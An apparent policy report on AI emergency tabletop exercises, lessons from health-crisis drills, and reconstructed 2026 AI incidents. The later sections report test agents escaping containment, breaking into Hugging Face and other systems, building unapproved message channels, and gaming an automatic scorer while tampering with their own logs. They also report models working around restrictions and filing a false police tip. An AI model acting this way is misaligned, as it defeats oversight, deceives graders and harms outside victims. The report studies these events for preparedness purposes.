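The Two Moonshots scenario is less urgent because it doesn't begin with deaths or damage. US intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs.

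The players needed to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They also wanted to know if the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

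Technical testing could answer only some of these questions. A government laboratory could check whether the company's system performed as well as the company said. But the players' sense of urgency also depended on how they defined AGI, so two players could accept the same test results and still disagree about how much time was left. Officials facing such a claim would do better to ask whether the system has a particular ability, such as breaking into a bank's network without help, than whether it is AGI.

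### Earlier games and newer designs

Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a 2017 role-playing exercise, is the longest-running AI strategy game in this literature. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team can take two policy actions and decide how to invest in AI research, and it can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then decides what happens.

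Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments usually reacted slowly and that cooperation was difficult, even after teams had signed agreements. Company teams emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it less priority in private. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. States and the public were always catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI. Officials in the later exercises were in a similar position, because they had to rely on developers for information.

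The game was mainly a tool for teaching about competition over years, so it is less useful for decisions made within hours. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had also helped design the game and decided the results of players' actions. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and their findings are better read as experienced facilitators' impressions than as measurements.

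In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began holding exercises with the companies that would have to respond to an incident. CISA ran two, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, with participants from industry, the federal government and other countries. They practised sharing information about a cyber incident involving AI and examined companies' response procedures. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook. This was a more practical test than asking players which playbooks they would like, but it covered only cyber incidents.

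On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise about an invented crisis over Taiwan. A bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives played the US government, and an AI agent played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. In each of three moves, both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than the other.

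In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans defended the main transport sites, it also attacked the logistics software and IT services that shipping companies use. In the third move, it attacked the data that people and AI systems use to schedule cargo. It aimed to delay the Americans and leave them unsure whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. CSIS concluded that intelligence agencies need AI experts on staff or "a phone call away".

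This was one game with simple rules, so it provides little evidence of how China would behave. But it raises a problem that the RAND exercises mostly avoid. The RAND players could trust their briefing, whereas a real attacker might have altered the data behind it. Officials would then need to ask whether anyone had checked a fact through a second, unconnected source.

AI companies are holding exercises too. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of possible scenarios but do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that executives at several AI companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Much of their planning concerns the political reaction and focuses on educating members of Congress. The companies may also have plans for a technical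 response that they keep private.

Finance ministries may hold exercises next. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October 2026 that the G7 group of large economies intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials had not set a date. But the G7's own statement, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* reported it, mentioned only discussions about cyber risks from frontier models and about collective preparedness.

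### Weaknesses in the evidence

None of these exercises had a comparison group. RAND, for example, did not give half of its Robot Insurgency groups a quick attribution and see whether they chose better responses than the others. The exercises therefore show what players asked for, but not how much it would have helped. Some of the facts they requested might not have changed their decisions.

Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players attribute the attack quickly, or give the country better protection for its infrastructure from the start, to see which additions change the response. They also suggest giving players a finished playbook and asking them to find its faults. These would be more demanding tests, especially if RAND randomly assigned similar groups to the different versions. RAND would also have to keep the rest of the scenario the same, which it did not do in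 the first four runs, where it made small changes between runs.

The second turn of Robot Insurgency is also easier than a real crisis would be, because players learn for certain after one week that AI agents carried out the attack. A real investigation could take months, or end with two agencies supporting different explanations. The players never had to decide what to do when an explanation was only probably right, as officials often would. The scenario also isn't evidence that a rogue AI is a likely culprit, because RAND chose to explore loss of control.

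Players could also ask for things without paying for them. Backup systems for finance, food and health care would be very expensive, and a minister with a fixed budget might choose something else. With only two hours and no preparation, players had no time to consult their departments. Some of the information they said was missing may already exist in an agency that nobody in the room could call. But a real official who could not find it in two hours would be no better off.

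RAND's choice of players may also have influenced the findings. For Robot Insurgency, RAND first recruited people from offices that worked on AI policy, then added others who were recommended or had shown an interest in AI. A minister who rarely thinks about AI might ask more basic questions, such as what a model's weights are or why the company cannot simply turn the system off.

### The questions players asked

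The table combines similar questions from five sets of exercises. A dash means the question does not appear among the main published findings, though individual players may have asked it.

| Question | Robot Insurgency | European exercises | Viral Uplift | Two Moonshots | Institute for Security and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable or dangerous is the AI, and how can we check what we hear about it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
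| What can we shut down, restrict or contain? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| What harm would our own response do? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Which countries should we work with? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| How serious is this, and how strongly should we respond? | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Which critical systems are most exposed? | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| What could happen next, and how long do we have? | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
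| What should we tell the public or those at risk? | Yes, in two of four runs | Yes | – | – | – |
| Who or what caused this, and was it deliberate? | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Attribution was a main finding only in Robot Insurgency, where the designers had hidden the attacker's identity. The European players already knew that criminals were misusing FlowGPT, and Two Moonshots had no attack to explain. Attribution may therefore be decisive when an emergency begins with an anonymous attack, but much less important otherwise. Players in all five sets of exercises needed a way to check claims about an AI system or what it was doing.

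The Robot Insurgency players wanted one rapid-analysis capability that could study an AI model and help trace an attack. They were unsure whether the government should build it or borrow experts from the AI companies, where most of the talent works. Borrowing experts would be quicker, but if the emergency involved one of those companies' models, officials would depend on the developer's account, as the European players had. They could ask a rival company's experts to check that account, though the rival might have reasons to make the model look dangerous.

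## Whether exercises improve the real response

RAND's players listed many things they wished they had known, but that doesn't show that they would handle a real AI emergency better. Exercises on AI are too new for anyone to tell whether they improve the real response. Health services have rehearsed for disasters for much longer, and some later faced an emergency like the one they had practised.

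### What researchers have measured

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) analysed 86 studies, about three quarters of them from the United States. After exercises, participants generally knew more about their emergency plans and felt more confident, and organisations found gaps in their plans. But only a few studies looked at the effect on a later emergency, and Skryabina and colleagues could not tell whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response.

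Newer research has not answered the question. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies to find out how public health agencies should design exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and most relied on participants' questionnaires or the organisers' own reflections. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

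Questionnaires tend to produce encouraging results. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a pandemic tabletop exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but a day with helpful colleagues could also raise people's confidence without making them more capable.

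Better evidence is hard to get because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data for comparing programmes.

### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Health staff in the city had held two exercises for such an attack less than nine weeks earlier. The first was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. The second was a live exercise in which ambulance crews and hospitals responded in real time to a simulated bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties.

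*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better trained than the 50 who had not, but the two groups rated their own performance and their organisation's coordination and communication similarly.

In the survey, 24 of the 28 participants who had attended the live exercise also said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of 13 for the tabletop exercise. This is only weak evidence that live exercises work better, because the tabletop figure comes from very few people, and commanders and ward staff may need different things from an exercise. It still matters for AI because most published AI exercises are discussions.

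The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Both exercises had tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. The plan was still unfinished in May, but one responder said the live exercise had given managers enough confidence to use it on the night. Ambulance controllers therefore didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Another responder had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this had saved lives.

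The plan also helped staff who had missed the exercises, which could be why the two groups rated their performance similarly. But Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling their findings "strong objective evidence", because they relied on what volunteers remembered months later and did not compare patients' survival with what would have happened without the exercises.

### A coronavirus exercise in South Korea

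On 17 December 2019, two dozen South Korean specialists worked through a scenario in which a family catches pneumonia on a trip to China and infects colleagues and medical workers. According to The Japan Times (2020), one of the experts said the exercise led directly to tools that the country used against Covid-19 less than a month later.

South Korea's disease control agency had set up a laboratory task force in 2018 to identify unknown diseases. Its staff had already written a procedure for testing patients with an unexplained respiratory illness for a list of known germs. Kim, Kang and colleagues recount in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that the staff realised during the exercise that they also needed a test to detect any coronavirus, including a new one.

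China announced the Wuhan outbreak two weeks later. The task force added a general coronavirus test to its procedure and used it on the first suspected patient, who arrived on 7 January, five days before China released the virus's genome. That patient tested negative, but the fifth suspected patient tested positive, and on 20 January the agency confirmed the country's first case by comparing the sample with the published genome. All 18 regional public laboratories were using the general test by 24 January. By 9 March, 118 institutions could test specifically for the new virus and together handle about 20,000 tests a day.

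The exercise deserves only part of the credit. Kim and colleagues, describing their own agency's work, say that the task force added the test partly because of the exercise and partly because of reports that a new coronavirus was the cause. South Korea had also had a serious outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. The team already had a laboratory and a procedure, and the exercise probably saved days by showing what was missing from them.

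### Lessons left open in Britain and the United States

In February 2016, almost four years before the Covid-19 pandemic, British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing on how South Korea had handled its outbreak. The Department of Health was supposed to assign these actions but never did, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and nobody completed the briefing on South Korea.

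Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days working through a simulated influenza pandemic. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. A committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, apparently without mentioning that conclusion. The committee asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home and on more radical ways to slow the virus, but it never met again. Officials left both topics out of the work plan for the new board that was supposed to act on Cygnus.

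The board was meant to finish by early 2018, but it soon ran short of staff as the government moved people to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. It did not meet for a year from November 2018, and in June 2020 work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. An exercise can therefore leave leaders too confident if they take the follow-up committee as proof that somebody is fixing the problems.

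The no-deal planning also did some good in an emergency it was not designed for. Ministers told the inquiry that it had given the government about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy and a better understanding of supply chains.

In August 2019, during the main stage of the US exercise Crimson Contagion, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals spent four days responding to a simulated outbreak of a new strain of bird flu. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists problems that became familiar a few months later in the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, needles or drugs. Staff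 were also unsure how to use the Defense Production Act to relieve the shortages.

The covering message is dated 9 December 2019 and the report January 2020, so there was almost no time to act on the final version, but officials had known about the problems since August. According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons.

This was part of a wider pattern. US agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Biodefense* (2021) that the agencies did not routinely examine the results together for recurring problems. GAO found the same failure again in *Biodefense* (2023).

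### Why some lessons led to action

In South Korea, the task force that discovered the missing test was also responsible for laboratory testing, so it could add the test itself. In Britain, no one was responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice, and those from Exercise Cygnus were assigned to a board that depended on other people's staff and attention. In the United States, HHS was responsible for acting on the lessons but could not instruct the departments whose help it needed.

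Money mattered too. South Korea had expanded its hospital isolation capacity and its network of laboratories after MERS, so adding one test was a small step. The changes in Manchester were also small, such as fixing problems with blood supplies. But HHS needed billions of dollars from Congress, which exercise organisers could not provide.

A longer gap between an exercise and an emergency gives officials more time to fix problems, but also more time to forget the lessons and move on to other priorities. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus and finished about a third of the work, while South Korea had less than five weeks between its exercise and its first confirmed case. One Manchester responder doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months.

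These comparisons can't show how much each factor mattered, because the exercises also differed in size and difficulty. Building a national stockpile of masks is much harder than adding a laboratory test. South Korea's success is also well known partly because the rehearsal closely resembled the real event. But it would take little effort to give every lesson from an AI exercise an owner, a budget and a deadline.

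The British inquiry similarly recommended that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months, and a plan naming who will do what within six. The British government said it would aim to publish findings within three months of its largest exercises but might need up to twelve, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. A twelve-month wait would be slow for AI, because developers could replace the models in the scenario before the findings came out.

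### What a game can establish

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions against an opponent or a changing situation. One game can be enough to reveal a gap, because someone can check afterwards whether it is real. If players can't work out who may order a data centre to disconnect, lawyers can look for the answer in the law. The US Department of Health and Human Services lacked authority over other departments, and that would have been true whichever virus the organisers had chosen.

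A game, such as RAND's rogue AI exercise, can't show how likely its scenario is. Its designers also decide which gaps the players can find. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus when there were still few cases. AI exercises that always began after a model had escaped would have the same flaw, since players would never have to decide whether an early warning justified a shutdown.

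Games are also a weak guide to what real leaders would do. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers faced an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT playing Russia. The players had five turns to deal with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model chose each Russian move after weighing national priorities, the influence of different institutions and the risk of escalation.

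The model was good at creating dilemmas. It generated a legal justification for the platform, and the allies had to debate how to rebut it in public. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations and staged media footage, which split the players over whether to press on or hold back. A game can therefore reveal moves a team had not prepared for, even if the real opponent might never make them.

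But specialists on Russia thought the model was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took the sudden, disproportionate risks that they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the model's instructions, which penalised escalation and did not describe President Putin's personal style. The model's caution is therefore poor evidence of Russian restraint.

The game also had no version in which people played Russia, so it can't show whether the model did better or worse than human players would have. To find out, researchers would need to give the same scenario to many human teams and run the model on it many times, then compare how often each chose a given move. Even close agreement would show only that the model resembled people playing a game, who don't face the consequences a real leader would.

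### Testing a one-page playbook

Defenders of exercises can reply that finding out what people don't know is a useful result in itself. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion support this argument, because both gave governments a largely accurate list of weaknesses before Covid-19. The British inquiry accepts that exercises are expensive and distract ministers, but still recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the earlier lessons.

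The reply is right that exercises can produce a list of gaps, but the list is useful only if it changes a decision. Exercises may also miss important gaps. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in a series of health exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps.

Researchers could learn more by testing whether written instructions help. One Manchester responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an action card and followed its instructions to set up the control room. A similar page might help in an AI emergency. To test this, researchers could give it to half of the groups playing the same scenario and give the other half a page of general background on AI, so that any difference would come from the instructions and not just from having something to read.

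The researchers would choose the groups at random and decide beforehand what to measure. They could record how long each group took to reach the developer's emergency contact, whether it saved the system's logs before a shutdown, and whether it cut off a service that patients needed. Judges would score the decisions without knowing which page each group had.

Four groups would be too few. Suppose two have the playbook and two remember to save the logs. Even if the playbook is useless, there is a one in six chance that the two groups with the playbook are the two that save the logs. With eight groups, four with the playbook and four that save the logs, the chance of a perfect match falls to one in 70.

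If 30% of groups without the playbook saved the logs and 70% of groups with it did, researchers would need about 48 groups in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 12 players in each group, that is about 576 people. A trial that large would be possible for an organisation that runs exercises as often as RAND does.

A cheaper design, like the one used in the trial of surgical-crisis checklists, would have each team play two different emergencies, with a playbook for only one. The playbook would have to be specific to that emergency, or teams that had it in their first emergency would also use its advice in the second.

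The trial should also include a scenario that the playbook doesn't fit. For example, following the playbook might mean disconnecting a model that a hospital's drug orders depend on. If groups with the playbook disconnected the model more often than the other groups, the playbook would have made them less careful. Repeating the scenario with the same people six months later would show how much they had forgotten.

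Such a trial would still measure only whether groups took the steps that its designers thought were right. To learn whether those steps reduce harm, researchers would need records from real incidents. Companies and governments could record which staff had practised and automatically log the time of each alert, call and shutdown. Investigators could then compare the actions of practised and unpractised teams without relying on what people remembered months later, as researchers had to in the Manchester study.

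## What decision-makers knew in the AI incidents of 2026

After several AI incidents in 2026, the companies involved published the times of some of their alerts, decisions and shutdowns. Researchers can use these accounts to reconstruct what people knew when they had to decide, instead of relying on simulated exercises. The attack on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models, is the most fully documented because both Hugging Face and the company responsible described what happened.

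### A weekend break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. Dubach, a writer who compared the companies' accounts, dates their entry into Hugging Face's main systems to Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. Its staff could tell that the intruder was a large group of AI agents, but not whose they were.

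Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, lists what the company knew by then. The agents had reached some internal datasets and obtained several credentials, the keys and passwords for its services. The company had found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether they had reached any customer data.

Hugging Face had already fixed the vulnerability the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their own access keys as a precaution. These were no-regret actions because none depended on who was responsible, and they ended the intrusion a week before anyone could name its source. Hugging Face only had to remove an intruder, but the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had a much greater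 need to know who was responsible because they were deciding whether to confront China or cooperate with it.

During the investigation, Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Nobody had planned for this. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It estimates that it finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it, which a hospital or bank could do without knowing anything about the next attack.

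The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but Hugging Face's services survived. The harm was limited partly by the agents' own behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agents gave the cloud system a destructive command, they set it to only simulate the action. Hugging Face had no control over that choice and could not have counted on it.

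### How OpenAI found out

In its notice, Hugging Face mentioned two possible sources for the agents: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was right, because the agents came from a developer's own test. After the source was known, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that staff had suspected a frontier lab because the agents were so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. But a reader who relied on the notice would have looked for a criminal or a hostile state.

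OpenAI had evidence that could have identified the source of the attack, but took time to connect that evidence to the attack. The following timeline draws on Hugging Face's notice, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and two Axios reports, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

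| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages in a way nobody had approved | They let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | OpenAI knew that the agents had compromised an internal service | It repaired the service and resumed training |
| 13 July | Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access |
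| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that the intruder was a group of AI agents, but not whose | It published its notice, having already told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew that someone had attacked Hugging Face | As a customer, it asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI had an alert about unusual activity in its own systems | It began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI had evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | It told the public the next day |

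OpenAI therefore identified the source of the intrusion itself, a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had brought in forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement, but it learned the source only in the week of OpenAI's announcement, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

Accounts of that week differ. People who spoke to Reuters, including a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the two companies first communicated on 20 July, but OpenAI's report gives 17 July. Both dates could be right if those people did not count a routine question from a customer. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. It is also unclear which authorities knew. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which declined to comment, while *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) refers to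 local police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that nobody knew whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

OpenAI discovered the link partly because its agents misbehaved again. On 19 July, they broke into some of the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The alert in the table, from the same day, probably concerned this break-in. OpenAI has said it realised that its test was connected to the Hugging Face attack only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found during its own investigation. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, tracing the attack to OpenAI might have taken much longer.

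Publishing early probably helped too. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had described the attack in public. Companies often wait to announce an attack until they understand it, but here the people who could explain it worked at OpenAI. Hugging Face might have found the source sooner if, on 13 July, it had asked the few companies that develop frontier models to search their records for connections to its servers. It would have needed the right contacts, though, and OpenAI might not have searched in the right place.

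### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the unapproved message channel and sometimes reaching the internet without permission. When the alert came on 27 June, the staff on call traced it to the same channel and decided the test could continue. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

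These signals are easier to pick out now than they were in June. OpenAI often ran many tests at once, and people familiar with the work told Reuters that employees struggled to watch them all. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default, although it carefully monitored agents doing ordinary internal work. The employee also said that models had broken out of their test environments before, and that the company always tried to fix the flaws they had used.

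That history may explain the decision of 6 July. Like the fire commanders in Klein's study, OpenAI's staff seem to have recognised a familiar type of problem and applied the usual remedy. They repaired the service, removed the message channel, and resumed training. Two days later the agents had built a new channel by a different method. The repair would have been enough for faulty software, but these agents kept looking for other ways to finish their task.

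OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods when the approved tools failed. Knowing this might also have changed the decision on 6 July, because staff would have had reason to expect a second attempt. Keeping the test paused for a week would have caused little disruption compared with what followed, and it would have been easy to reverse.

### What the companies corrected later

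OpenAI's announcement on 21 July established who was responsible, but several other facts remained unsettled for days or weeks. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions about the incident at a media event that day because the investigation was ongoing.

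The number of victims was the most urgent of these unsettled facts, because other victims might still need help. On 28 July, a week after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also broken into four accounts on four other services. Reporters asked Sam Altman the next day whether there could be more, and he answered, "There could be, yeah" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face also had to clarify that the cloud company Modal Labs had not been hacked. The agents had used a system that one of Modal's customers had left open.

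According to Dubach, Hugging Face also corrected its wording on the length of the attack, to make clear that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its systems. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections are not a failure of public reporting, because they let readers see what each organisation knew and when. Dating corrections is also sensible for governments, which will have to publish facts in an emergency before they are certain of them.

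The agents' motive took longest to explain. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had been looking for answers to a test. But in a 91-page analysis published on 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it appear that they had solved the tasks honestly. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions as part of this effort.

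Knowing the true motive in July would hardly have changed the response, since Hugging Face would have fixed the same vulnerability and replaced the same credentials. The motive matters more to people who train models or write rules for training, because it suggests that a model under pressure to score well may learn to deceive whoever is grading it. Knowing about the tampering could have mattered sooner, because investigators who trusted the agents' own records on the first day might have drawn the wrong conclusions.

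METR and Redwood's work is the best outside evidence on the attack, but OpenAI requested it and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excludes the decision to continue the test on 27 June, the repair on 6 July and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. For those events, the public depends mostly on OpenAI's 37-page report, which also omits the instructions that its researchers gave the agents. No law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Alabama's attorney general has since sent the company a subpoena, and the Senate has opened an investigation, which could produce a more independent account.

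### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had given more evidence that the models behaved well and the safeguards worked.

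OpenAI also introduced a new rule for alerts. According to Fortune (2026), monitoring tools should warn staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must immediately pause the training or test if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a full trigger because it sets the evidence, the deadline and the action in advance. It also makes stopping the default: in June staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed to show that nothing was wrong.

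Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its agents had already reached outside systems during tests that summer. In September, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

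On 20 September, another of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet during training. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This differed from June, when staff received a warning and decided against stopping. A playbook would therefore need a separate step in which somebody checks that a shutdown has worked.

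The escape prompted a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which OpenAI announced publicly on 25 September. It was broader than the first and covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the company's most capable models, though people could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged when it had met them. It had to confirm that its repairs worked and finish further attempts to break its own defences. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with more work on the model's behaviour.

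OpenAI described the September escape as less serious than earlier incidents, yet it stopped more of its work than it had in August. This was probably because a model had reached the internet again after two months of repairs, which cast doubt on those repairs. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

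OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually try to find weaknesses in the containment. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of that system, it should keep working when other systems fail and stop the models if it breaks down itself.

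If the system had worked as described, it would have saved more than two hours on 20 September. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. It also covers only work on OpenAI's research computers, so it could not have taken back the credentials the agents obtained from Hugging Face or stopped a copy of a model running elsewhere.

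### Victims who learned months later

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models accessed did not notice until Anthropic told them. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

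Anthropic later assessed these incidents as misaligned behaviour within a narrow scope. Each involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its exercise and did not hide what it had done. These differences from the Hugging Face attack matter for judging severity, because one agent that leaves its records intact is much easier to investigate than 700 that coordinate. But this is the company's own assessment, and the victims could not make one themselves.

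In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If the agent had reached them, patients would have gone three months without a warning.

It can also remain unclear who was responsible for an incident. In September the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education civil rights website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence that anyone had affected its website or databases. An official with only these statements could not tell whether the attempt had failed or had never happened as described.

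On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

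In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, which didn't require knowing that an AI had written it. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and two months would then have been far too long to wait for a correction. The police would have needed only a short message from Anthropic identifying the tip to ignore.

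### A warning before any harm

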